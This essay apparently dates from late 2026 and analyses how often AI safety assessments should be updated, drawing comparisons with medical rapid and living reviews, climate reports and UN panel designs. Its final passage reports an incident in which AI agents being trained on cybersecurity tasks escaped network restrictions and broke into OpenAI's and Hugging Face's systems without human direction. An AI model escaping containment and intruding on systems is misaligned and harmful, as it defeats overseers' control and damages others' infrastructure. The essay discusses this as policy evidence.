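Each extra reader helps less than the one before. Suppose each reader has a one-in-five chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. Then n readers all miss it with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is 51% for three readers, 11% for ten and 1% for twenty. Nobody knows the real chances, but going from three readers to ten would probably help much more than going from ten to seventy.

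The assumption that reviewers find errors independently is weak. People who work in the same small field tend to overlook the same things, so twenty of them may catch few more errors than three would. The absence of companies and civil society groups may therefore matter more than the drop in the number of reviewers. In 2024, the on-record objection that the interim report was too negative came from a government's nominee.

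### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have tested the effects of shortening reviews. A full systematic review takes 67 weeks on average from registering the plan to publication, so researchers often produce a rapid review instead, which drops or shortens some steps. *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* lists eight common shortcuts, such as searching fewer databases, ignoring older studies, including only studies in English, using a single reviewer and skipping the checks on study quality. Most of them save time on finding studies, as Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2016) also point out in *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews*.

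*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) is the largest test. It used 2,512 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. Each review pooled several studies on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether patients died. Marshall's team recalculated each result first from all the studies, and then without those that a particular shortcut would have missed.

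Each result is an odds ratio, the odds of the outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The table gives the share of reviews in each group. The remaining reviews changed by 5% to 20%.

| Shortcut | Odds ratio changed by less than 5% | Changed by 20% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, a database of medical papers | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| Use only the last 20 years | 71% | 10% | 11% |
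| Use only studies with at least 50 people | 68% | 10% | 10% |
| Use only studies with at least 200 people | 28% | 14% | 45% |
| Use only the last five years | 19% | 19% | 49% |
| Use only the largest study | 34% | 43% | 2% |

Searching only PubMed did the least harm, because PubMed contained 89% of the studies. Even so, about one review in ten either lost all its data or had its odds ratio change by 20% or more. That is close to the limit found in a survey cited by Marshall and colleagues, in which 556 guideline developers and policymakers would tolerate a median risk of 10% that a rapid review gave them a wrong answer. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a treatment can still be worth recommending after its odds ratio changes by 20%.

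None of the shortcuts systematically made treatments look better or worse. When a shortcut changed whether a result was statistically significant, it usually made a significant result non-significant. A rapid review is therefore more likely to miss an effect than to report one that the full review didn't find.

Real rapid reviews may do worse than the simulated ones. Marshall's team assumed reviewers would find every relevant study in PubMed, and tested one shortcut at a time, whereas a team in a hurry may take several.

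Marshall and colleagues reanalyzed 60 Cochrane reviews and found that shortened searches were likely to change the conclusion in 8% to 27% of cases, depending on the method. The most reliable method saved little work, since it still required searching three databases and going through reference lists by hand.

Marshall and colleagues also describe a comparison of 16 pairs of rapid and full reviews on the same topics. The conclusions differed in important ways in two pairs (12.5%), but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

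A smaller study, *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, tested two shortcuts together. On each of two cancer topics, three people separately produced a rapid review, and all of them reached the same conclusion as the Cochrane review. But on one topic, the Cochrane authors would have been less certain of their conclusion if they had seen only the studies the rapid reviews found. The study covered only two cancer topics, so it can't show how well these shortcuts work where the evidence is more scattered.

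### How far this applies to AI

The medical studies mostly measure the effect of a shorter search, while Bengio's team mainly cut the number of outside readers. Marshall and colleagues couldn't simulate the effect of using fewer reviewers, so their percentages don't directly measure it.

Consulting only three or five outside specialists may still have an effect similar to searching one database instead of four for a medical review. Bengio and colleagues don't mention a fixed search of databases in their account of how they produced the 2026 report. The writers start from the research they know, and outside specialists can point out what they missed. With fewer specialists, the team is more likely to miss a relevant study.

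An AI report would lose very little by ignoring older studies, although doing so ruined about half of the medical reviews. Only five of the 168 references in the First Key Update date from before 2023.

However, missing a single study can distort an AI report more than a medical review. A medical review usually pools its studies, so one missing study moves the average only a little. Many of the figures in an AI report are the best result so far, such as the highest score on a test. Such a figure depends only on the study with the highest score, so it is wrong if the writers miss that study. The medical result for using only the largest study is therefore a useful warning, since the odds ratio changed by 20% or more in 43% of cases.

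Most of the report's conclusions are qualitative, such as the statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, so nobody can calculate a percentage change in them. For these conclusions, the range of 8% to 27% is a better guide than any change in an odds ratio, though still a rough one.

If outdated and mistaken conclusions do equal harm, a quick update is worthwhile when the chance that the old conclusion has changed is greater than the extra chance of error from a shorter review. Shojania and colleagues found that about 15% of medical reviews showed signs of being out of date within a year. Since shortcuts change the conclusion in 8% to 27% of cases, a rapid yearly update of a typical medical review would gain little and might do harm.

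AI differs from medicine because more of the conclusions change. The Key Updates revisited six prominent findings from January 2025, and four needed revising within ten months. The share for the whole report must be lower, because the team chose subjects where a lot had happened. On a slow-moving subject such as overall employment, a quick update risks new mistakes for little benefit. But a yearly report at its average age is off by a factor of about 3.5 on the length of tasks that AI can complete, a far larger error than shortcuts typically caused in medicine.

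### Preprints and company documents

Checking matters more when the sources haven't been peer reviewed. The First Key Update acknowledges that many studies of AI and biological weapons lack peer review or independent replication.

As in the interim report, an asterisk marks industry sources. In both Key Updates, it means that an AI company published the source or that at least half the authors of a preprint work for AI companies. Because the asterisk depends on who produced a source, it doesn't show whether the source was peer reviewed.

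| Reference list | References | With an asterisk | Listed as preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update | 168 | 44 (26%) | 72 (43%) |
| Second Key Update | 175 | 40 (23%) | 99 (57%) |
| 2026 full report, first 180 references | 180 | 67 (37%) | About 80 (45%) |

The first part of the full report's reference list has a higher share of asterisks, mainly because it begins with companies' descriptions of their own products. Of the first 40 references, 31 have an asterisk. Of the next 140, 26% do, the same share as in the First Key Update. On this evidence, the Key Updates did not rely more heavily on companies than the full report did.

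The true shares are somewhat higher because the marking is incomplete. The First Key Update has no asterisk on web pages from Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind. The 2026 full report does have an asterisk on one of these pages, which describes Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video.

The definition of the asterisk also leaves a gap. The First Key Update cites the preprint of DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model and marks it with an asterisk. The Second cites the version in the journal *Nature* without one, although the research came from the same company. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues define the asterisk more broadly, to cover any paper with more than half its authors at AI companies. But the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, has no asterisk there, even though most of its authors worked at Google.

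A source with an asterisk can still be unfavourable to the industry. Researchers at Apple wrote one of the most sceptical papers cited in the First Key Update, on reasoning models failing at problems above a certain complexity, and it has an asterisk.

The proportion also varies widely around this average from subject to subject. In the First Key Update's section on biological risk, 9 of the 16 sources have an asterisk, including all five cited for the statement that AI could help with obtaining pathogens and fixing laboratory errors. In the section on jobs, only 1 of 11 does. Economists can study employment with public data, but outsiders usually can't test a model for dangerous knowledge before its release, so readers depend most on companies for information about biological risk, which is the risk that worries governments most.

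Pouget and colleagues argue that a report can't stay current without relying on sources that haven't been peer reviewed. Peer-reviewed research is preferable for scientific rigour, but the companies that build the most capable systems hold the latest information about them. Researchers also often publish important AI work without waiting for peer review so that it can have an effect sooner.

Peer review can delay publication by many months. DeepSeek released the R1 paper as a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in September. The AI time horizon doubles nearly twice in eight months, so a report limited to journal articles would be almost as out of date when it came out as the 2025 full report was at its average age.

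Bengio's team already accepts preprints, which addresses the delay from peer review but not the lack of access to data that companies keep private. Pouget and colleagues want future assessments to draw on more of this data, but they warn that commercial interests, legal worries and competition could affect what companies choose to share. Someone would have to vet the shared data rigorously.

Peer review is too slow to be a condition for inclusion, but including studies that haven't been through it makes a lighter review of the report harder to defend. If no journal has checked a study, the report's own reviewers may be the first outsiders to question it. The Second Key Update had the highest share of preprints, 57%, and the fewest named commenters, three.

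### The case against frequent updates

The best-supported objection to frequent updates is that they get less scrutiny. The 2025 updates list fewer reviewers, and the medical studies show that shortcuts sometimes change conclusions. However, nobody has measured how many errors the Key Updates contain compared with a full report, and the errors that are easy to find are minor.

A mistake in an update doesn't last long if the next full report corrects it. The Second Key Update was the latest assessment of safeguards for only ten weeks. More review can also introduce problems. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the UN's climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

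Concern that a shorter review means less scrutiny is a better reason to add reviewers than to publish less often. Ten more people, ideally including some from companies and civil society groups, could read an update of about 20 pages in a week or two.

Officials may also stop trusting a report that keeps reversing its conclusions. Some reversals are almost certain. If each conclusion independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, an update with ten conclusions has a 65% chance of containing at least one mistake, and two such updates together have an 88% chance. The early o3 scores in the Chair's note are a real example.

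But an outdated report is wrong too, and its readers may not know it. Officials may trust the writers more if they explain what changed and why. Both sides are guessing about whether corrections raise or lower officials' trust. The o3 case shows that early figures can be misleading, but not that anyone trusted the report less afterwards. A survey of officials before and after a correction would be better evidence than either argument.

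Frequent updates also give officials more to read, though not much more. The two updates together add roughly 40 pages to a full report of 156, not counting references, and an official in a hurry can read just the page of highlights in each. Working out which parts of the older report still apply takes longer, but the writers could reduce that work by listing the statements each update replaces.

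Laws take years, so a report that is a few months out of date may matter little to legislators. A parliament that will vote in two years doesn't need a new test score every quarter. However, slow lawmaking makes it more important for drafters to start with accurate information, because their mistakes are hard to undo.

Governments also use faster tools than laws. The Second Key Update lists the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the second version of China's safety framework and a G7 reporting framework, all introduced or updated since January 2025. The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in the same period. This is reasonable evidence that some important decisions happen between yearly reports, though it doesn't show that the Key Updates influenced any of them.

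Some decisions can't wait even for a Key Update. Marshall and colleagues give the example of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when officials sometimes had only weeks, days or hours to act. Governments might have as little time after a serious attack involving AI, and would have to rely on whatever assessment was already available.

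## How conclusions can be written to last

An official may have to rely on a report many months after its reviewers finished, so the writers have to word it for that reader too. Careful wording can show how old a measurement is and which way things have probably moved since. The choice of subjects also matters, because some findings change much more slowly than others.

### Wording a finding

The simplest technique is to date every figure. In the 2026 full report, Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems scored "under 2% overall" on the mathematics test FrontierMath when it came out in 2024, a statement that will still be true in 2040. Elsewhere they write, "For now, reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible", and the reader must check the introduction to learn that "now" means before December 2025. Naming the model, such as GPT-5, works almost as well as giving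 a date, since readers can look up when it came out.

A conclusion about a trend usually stays accurate longer than one about a current level. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time, and that this length "has been doubling approximately every seven months". By the first half of 2026 it had tripled to 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of predictions about AI. A reader who knew the trend would have expected that rise, but not until about October.

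Trends change too, and the difference compounds. Over two years, half an hour grows to about 5 hours if it doubles every seven months. At METR's newest estimate of 3.6 months, it grows to about 50. (That estimate is for tasks completed half the time, so the comparison assumes that both lengths grow at the same rate.)

Ranges partly address this. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance "roughly 2-6x per year", but later write that progress at the upper end of current estimates could cut it by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. The later figure looks like a slip, because sixfold progress each year for four years gives a factor of about 1,300, while 10 to 100 is roughly what two- or threefold progress would give. The range itself is sound, but an official who read only the later sentence would badly underestimate how fast a rule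 based on computing power could stop working.

Writers can also tie a conclusion to a condition. In its key information on the future, the report projects that by 2030 AI systems will complete software tasks that take engineers several days, "if capabilities continue to improve at their current rate". The rate has since increased, so readers who know this can expect an earlier date.

Conditional conclusions are better still when they give one probability for now and another to use if the condition is met. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which skilled general forecasters estimated the chance of AI soon making six years' worth of progress in two. The forecasters put it at 8%, but at 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If that happens, an official can switch to the higher figure without waiting for a new edition.

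A statement that evidence is missing stays true until someone does the relevant study. Each section of the 2026 report lists such gaps. One is that there is "no single, comprehensive, and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities", and the writers count their own report among the "static snapshots". Even an outdated statement of this kind does little harm, because a reader who looks for the evidence will find it.

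With these techniques, the sentence on long tasks could have read: "As of November 2025, the best systems completed half of software tasks that take a person just over two hours. If the trend since 2019 continues, that time will reach about seven hours by the end of 2026." The forecast would still have been too low, since the best systems now manage tasks of about a working week, but readers would have known to check it. The techniques also make the text longer, and an executive summary, which busy readers rely on most, has the least room for the extra words.

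### The OECD scenarios

The 2026 report adds a set of four scenarios for AI in 2030, one of its two additions that deal directly with the future. The OECD developed the scenarios from evidence and expert opinion, and *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (OECD, 2026) contains the full analysis.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some hours-long tasks quickly, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
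| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can correct some of their own errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many month-long professional tasks | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but don't assign them probabilities. Almost any outcome fits one of the four, which makes the set very durable but doesn't help an official decide which to prepare for first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about three similar scenarios. On average, they gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, leaving about half for something in between.

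The "progress stalls" scenario is already very unlikely, because it assumes that capabilities stay roughly where they were in 2025, and they have risen a long way since. But some of the weaknesses it describes remain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. The pace of progress in 2026 fits "progress continues" or "progress accelerates", but the systems' reliability is closer to "progress slows".

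Officials use scenarios mainly to find out where a plan would fail. For example, a rule that applies only to very large training runs might work if progress depends on ever larger models, but miss dangerous systems if progress comes from better algorithms. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from the UK Government Office for Science, describes scenarios as a way to find a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions, and adds that they "are not predictions". Scenarios also need revising, and the 2026 edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, has an annex of updates since April 2024.

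### Who made the forecasts

The report's other addition is a set of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the institute gathers them. The panel has 339 experts, including 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the US public.

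Participants answer five or six questions about once a month and explain their reasoning in writing. For quantities, such as a test score, they usually give a median, a low value that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 75% chance of falling below. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and ties rewards to accuracy with "proper scoring rules", under which people do best by giving their true beliefs. The Brier score is the classic example. A forecaster who gives an event probability p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If the forecaster really believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is:

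q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p = q, so exaggerating in either direction costs money. The incentive is much weaker for distant questions, because nobody can score a forecast for 2030 until then.

Some groups were more likely to respond than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members work on AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed.

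The 2026 report uses only a few of the panel's answers. The experts' median forecast was that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. They also expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 and self-driving vehicles to still be in limited use.

### How the forecasts have done

Both FrontierMath forecasts were much too low. They covered the test's three easier tiers, and by September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the fourth, made up of research-level problems. A model with that score has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers, more than three years earlier than the experts expected.

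The test also changed. Bengio and colleagues note that more than 60 mathematicians had vetted the problems. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the easier tiers and removed five, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If a third of the original answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, so the forecast of 75% may have been impossible to meet on the original test.

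The panel also underestimated how soon AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The median expert put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the news site AIGazine. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

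Events with a 20% chance do happen, so this alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong. But if they spread the 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they gave the event only about a 5% chance of happening by September 2026. On the Brier score, the 20% forecast gets a penalty of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

A third forecast closes at the end of this month. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public said 3. In the 2026 report, the task length for 50% success was about five times the length for 80% success. If that ratio still holds, a length of one working week at 50% success implies about eight hours at 80%, more than twice the forecast. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030.

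Shorter forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions from a different survey with the results about a year later:

| Test | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
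| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Around the same time, OpenAI announced early o3 results that raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, so anyone who had seen them had less far to extrapolate.

Over longer periods, the errors are mostly underestimates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament, especially superforecasters, underestimated progress on three AI tests. It would be reasonable to treat the panel's later dates for AI capabilities as probably too late. There is less reason to do so for electricity, where progress depends on building power stations and data centres. The clearest errors so far are also in mathematics, where AI has advanced unusually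 fast.

### What an old forecast is still good for

A forecast goes out of date much as a measurement does, because it depends on what people knew when they made it. The panel first answered the FrontierMath question in mid-2025. By the end of the year, the best score was already 40.7%, so when the report came out in February 2026, the 55% forecast for 2027 was only about 14 points above that score. The same experts would probably have given a higher number by then.

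The starting figure can also turn out to be wrong. When the panel predicted how many US work hours AI would assist, the institute told participants that the current share was 2%. The researchers behind that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast, 18% by 2030, stayed the same, but the increase it implied fell from ninefold to little more than fourfold.

An old forecast is still useful as a warning sign. An official who read in February that experts expected a score of 75% by 2030, and in September that a model had scored 98% on harder problems, could conclude that AI was moving faster than the report assumed. A vaguer statement, such as "experts expect major progress", would not have allowed that comparison.

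Forecasts also show how much experts disagree. A quarter of the panel gave AI more than an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. On FrontierMath, Murphy and colleagues found that 23% of experts expected scores of at least 90% by 2030. Bengio and colleagues gave only the medians for FrontierMath. If they had included the 23%, readers would have known that a sizeable minority of experts expected scores that high. It would also make sense for a yearly report to add forecasts for the following 12 months, which readers could check before the next edition.

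### The narrower scope

The report's scope also affects how long it lasts. For 2026, Bengio limited it to "emerging risks" and dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright as separate topics. The writers explain that the evidence dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is most limited.

There is a good case for this. The writers and reviewers have limited time, and work on copyright law leaves them less of it for studying whether AI models recognise safety tests, where the evidence changed greatly within a year. Governments also have other sources on privacy and copyright, such as regulators and courts, but few on loss of control.

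However, narrowing the scope to fast-moving subjects makes the report as a whole go out of date sooner, which increases the need for updates. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of all findings on fast-moving subjects need revising within a year, but only a tenth of those on slow ones. A report with 50 findings of each kind would have 30 out of date after a year. A report with 80 findings on fast-moving subjects and 20 on slow ones would have 42.

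Not all of the dropped topics change slowly. AI's electricity use is growing quickly, and Bengio and colleagues still discuss it, but mainly as something that might limit the training of larger models. They give much less attention to its environmental effects. They also keep some material on bias, which they treat as a limitation of the technology. They cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. Some slow-changing subjects, including employment, keep their own sections.

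The January 2025 report is still the series' latest full treatment of the four dropped topics, and its evidence is now two years old. The UN panel won't publish its first comprehensive report until 2027. The 2026 report could have included a single page on each topic, with the main finding from 2025, the date of the evidence and any important change since. This would have taken the writers little time, because most of those findings probably needed only a quick check.

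## Other schedules for keeping an assessment current

A yearly report updates every topic on the same schedule, whether the evidence changes in a month or a decade. Some other fields, most clearly climate science, combine a slow report that covers everything with more frequent updates by a smaller team to the parts that go out of date first.

### Climate reports and their yearly refresh

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has completed six full assessments since 1988. Pouget and colleagues say a cycle usually takes five to seven years, though the last two reports on the physical science came out almost eight years apart, in September 2013 and August 2021.

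Review takes up much of that time. Governments agree on the outline and nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks the authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the answers. The 2021 report received about 78,000 comments. The International AI Safety Report has no such record of comments and answers.

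The authors agree on findings by discussion rather than by vote, as Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). If they can't agree, they may describe the competing interpretations. They also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

Representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Authors attend the session and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but governments can still remove a true statement. In 2014, when approving the summary on cutting emissions, they removed figures that grouped emissions by countries' income. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read. The procedure makes governments more committed to the summary, since a government that has approved a sentence can't easily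 dispute it in later negotiations.

A six-year cycle like the IPCC's would be far too slow for the fast-moving parts of AI. At the 4.4-month doubling time used earlier, the AI time horizon would double about 16 times in six years. The IPCC's special reports on single subjects follow the same procedure as its full assessments and are also slow. Governments asked for one on warming of 1.5°C in December 2015 and got it in October 2018.

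Since 2023, an international group of scientists has filled the gap with a yearly paper on the main climate figures. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), the journal's notice of the fourth update, puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years. This implies a rise of roughly 0.03°C a year, so a seven-year-old estimate would be about 0.2°C too low. This error of a sixth is much smaller than the ninefold error in the AI time horizon, but it matters because warming is so close to the limit governments agreed on.

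The group can work quickly because it has few methods to argue about. It follows the methods of the IPCC's 2021 report as closely as possible, according to the Science Media Centre's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 25*. The paper with the 2025 figures came out on 11 June 2026, a little over five months after the year ended. It had to pass a journal's peer review but didn't need government approval.

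The work still takes a lot of people. EU Reporter writes that more than 70 scientists from 56 institutions, including IPCC authors, contributed this year. From 2026, the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service contracts the work, so someone is now obliged to deliver it, which isn't true of the Key Updates.

The climate papers also cover the same list of quantities every time, whereas Bengio's team chose its subjects afresh for each Key Update. That let the team concentrate on whatever had changed most. A fixed list would also show readers what hadn't changed, and would prevent the writers from favouring the most dramatic results, even unintentionally.

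A fixed list for AI would be harder to maintain because tests become less useful over time. A score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't keep its meaning from year to year the way a degree of warming does. The team would need a rule for replacing tests, such as running the old and new versions on the same models, as METR did when it expanded its task set. Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) warns in its abstract that political and funding decisions threaten some of the ocean and satellite measurements they depend on.

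### Living reviews in medicine

The yearly climate papers still follow a calendar. In a living review, the evidence decides when to publish. It begins as an ordinary systematic review, and its authors commit in advance to three further rules:

1. Searching: the team repeats its search at a fixed interval, often every month, and screens whatever is new.
2. Revising: the team publishes a new version when a study could change the conclusion or how certain it is. Otherwise it records the date of the search and holds the study for later.
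3. Stopping: the team ends the updates when the answer is firm enough that another study is unlikely to change it, when new studies stop appearing, or when the question no longer matters to anyone making decisions.

The second rule saves the most work. If a monthly search finds two small trials that agree with the current answer, the team can leave them for the next revision. Readers still learn that the team searched last month and found nothing important, which they can't learn from a yearly report.

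Repeating a significance test at each revision raises the chance of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect and a team tests the pooled result at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Ten independent tests would give 40%, but each analysis reuses the earlier data. Teams can require stronger evidence at each revision, or report the estimate and its uncertainty without declaring a result significant.

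Living reviews have proved harder to keep current than to start. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 76 of them, most on COVID-19. The typical review had reached only its second version. Among those with a planned update interval and at least one update, about four in ten had gone more than three times that interval without another. None had a notice telling readers that updates had stopped.

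An abandoned living review is arguably worse than an ordinary old one, because readers may assume from the label that it is current. A sentence on the front page saying whether the review is still being updated would fix this. The Key Updates could include a similar sentence, since readers of the 2026 report would benefit from knowing whether to expect an update at all.

Bengio's team could hardly maintain 150 pages this way, but the method would suit a few narrow questions. One is whether AI systems help novices with the laboratory steps towards a biological weapon. The uplift studies on this question resemble medical trials and are few enough to review each one properly. The answer is also important and uncertain, and more studies are likely. The method would be a poor fit for a list of record benchmark scores, which would change almost every week.

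### Two reports on AI, one slow and one yearly

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports on AI, arguing that no single report could be fast, rigorous, comprehensive and politically accepted at once.

The UN would produce the slow assessment over a cycle of several years. Scientists and governments would write it together, roughly as in the IPCC, and it would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. The proposal treats the negotiation as valuable in itself, since the officials involved would meet again in other talks on AI. It also acknowledges that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, because later attempts to do so had gained less traction.

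One of those attempts is IPBES, the UN-linked body on biodiversity, whose cycle takes about three years. Governments help set the scope and approve the summaries, but usually in less detail. IPBES also accepts government reports, other literature without peer review, and indigenous knowledge. Pouget and colleagues note that this flexibility reduced consistency and relevance to policy.

The other report would come out at least yearly and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions. One advantage is that the academics could publish forecasts and scenarios, which governments would probably fight over if they had to approve them.

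This second report is close to the one Bengio already chairs, but with a permanent home and long-term funding. Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts:

| Host | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Close contact with AI developers, few political disputes | Small, mostly wealthy membership |
| OECD | Long record of yearly technical reports | China unlikely to join as an equal |
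| International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies | Independent and global | Funding often comes project by project |

They recommended formal links between the two reports, such as an agreement for the UN to request the yearly report as evidence for its own. But they advised against tying the publication dates together, since a dispute among governments could then delay the scientists' work.

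The proposal makes sense if each report covers only subjects that suit its pace. Access to computing power in poorer countries, for example, changes slowly enough for a report that takes three years, and governments have a stake in how the report describes them. The slow report would have to rely on the fast one for what the newest models can do, or leave the subject out.

### Half-yearly reports from working groups

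In April 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN panel, three researchers linked to Oxford proposed a faster design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). Robert Trager had also worked on the two-report paper. The proposal would have divided the subject among four working groups, covering capabilities and risks, economic and social impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development.

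Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would combine these into a yearly report, timed for the UN's annual meeting on AI governance. The committee could start drafting from the first set of reports and add the updates as they arrived. Groups could also publish extra reports on urgent developments.

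One proposal is to release each working-group report twice, first as a draft once the group has approved it, then as a final version after consultation with the committee. This would avoid much of the delay from review because officials could read the draft while the review continues, but they would need to notice that it is a draft.

With the same 55-day gap between evidence cutoff and publication as the first full International AI Safety Report, evidence on each topic would never be more than about eight months old. The time horizon would be off by a factor of at most 3.4, instead of nine. The workload would be heavy, because four groups of 15 to 20 people, most of them with other jobs, would each have to produce two documents a year.

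Governments would have kept a say over the yearly report through a council of 40 states. Any member could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. This would stop a single country from blocking a finding, which it can do when approval requires consensus. But 27 governments could overrule the scientists on a question of fact, and 14 could block approval of the report. Blocked approval seems the smaller danger, since the working groups would already have published their findings.

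### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly chose a simpler design for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created by resolution on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members and no council of governments above them. It must write one report a year, may write thematic briefs when it sees a need, and may update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The United States and China each have two members, the most any nationality can have. American scientists therefore help write the UN report, even though the US government no longer has a nominee on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report.

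Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute over this independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative role and more influence over nominations, while richer countries opposed any such influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms.

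The result resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists write reports that governments may comment on but don't approve. Pouget and colleagues thought that model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Only half of the two-report plan has happened. There are now two yearly scientific reports, both with Bengio in a leading role, but governments have not negotiated a slower report and accepted it as their own.

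The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report four months later, on 1 July. Bengio's other team, which writes the International AI Safety Report, takes five months for planning alone. The reference list includes a page dated 28 May, so the panel was still adding evidence about five weeks before publication. Its members affirmed only a "broad consensus" and are not expected to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In the same document, the panel promises to update the report through the year with thematic briefs. The next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

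Two briefs have appeared so far. The first, on 21 September, covered an incident between May and July in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past network restrictions. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. It concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones, but it gave no probability for a severe loss of control.

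The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is closer to a Key Update than anything else published in 2026. The February report had said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and within three months of the incident, officials had an expert assessment of new evidence on that subject. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and promises on the paper's page to post revisions at the same link and list earlier versions below. This is good practice for any interim update, because readers can check whether the wording has changed since someone quoted it.

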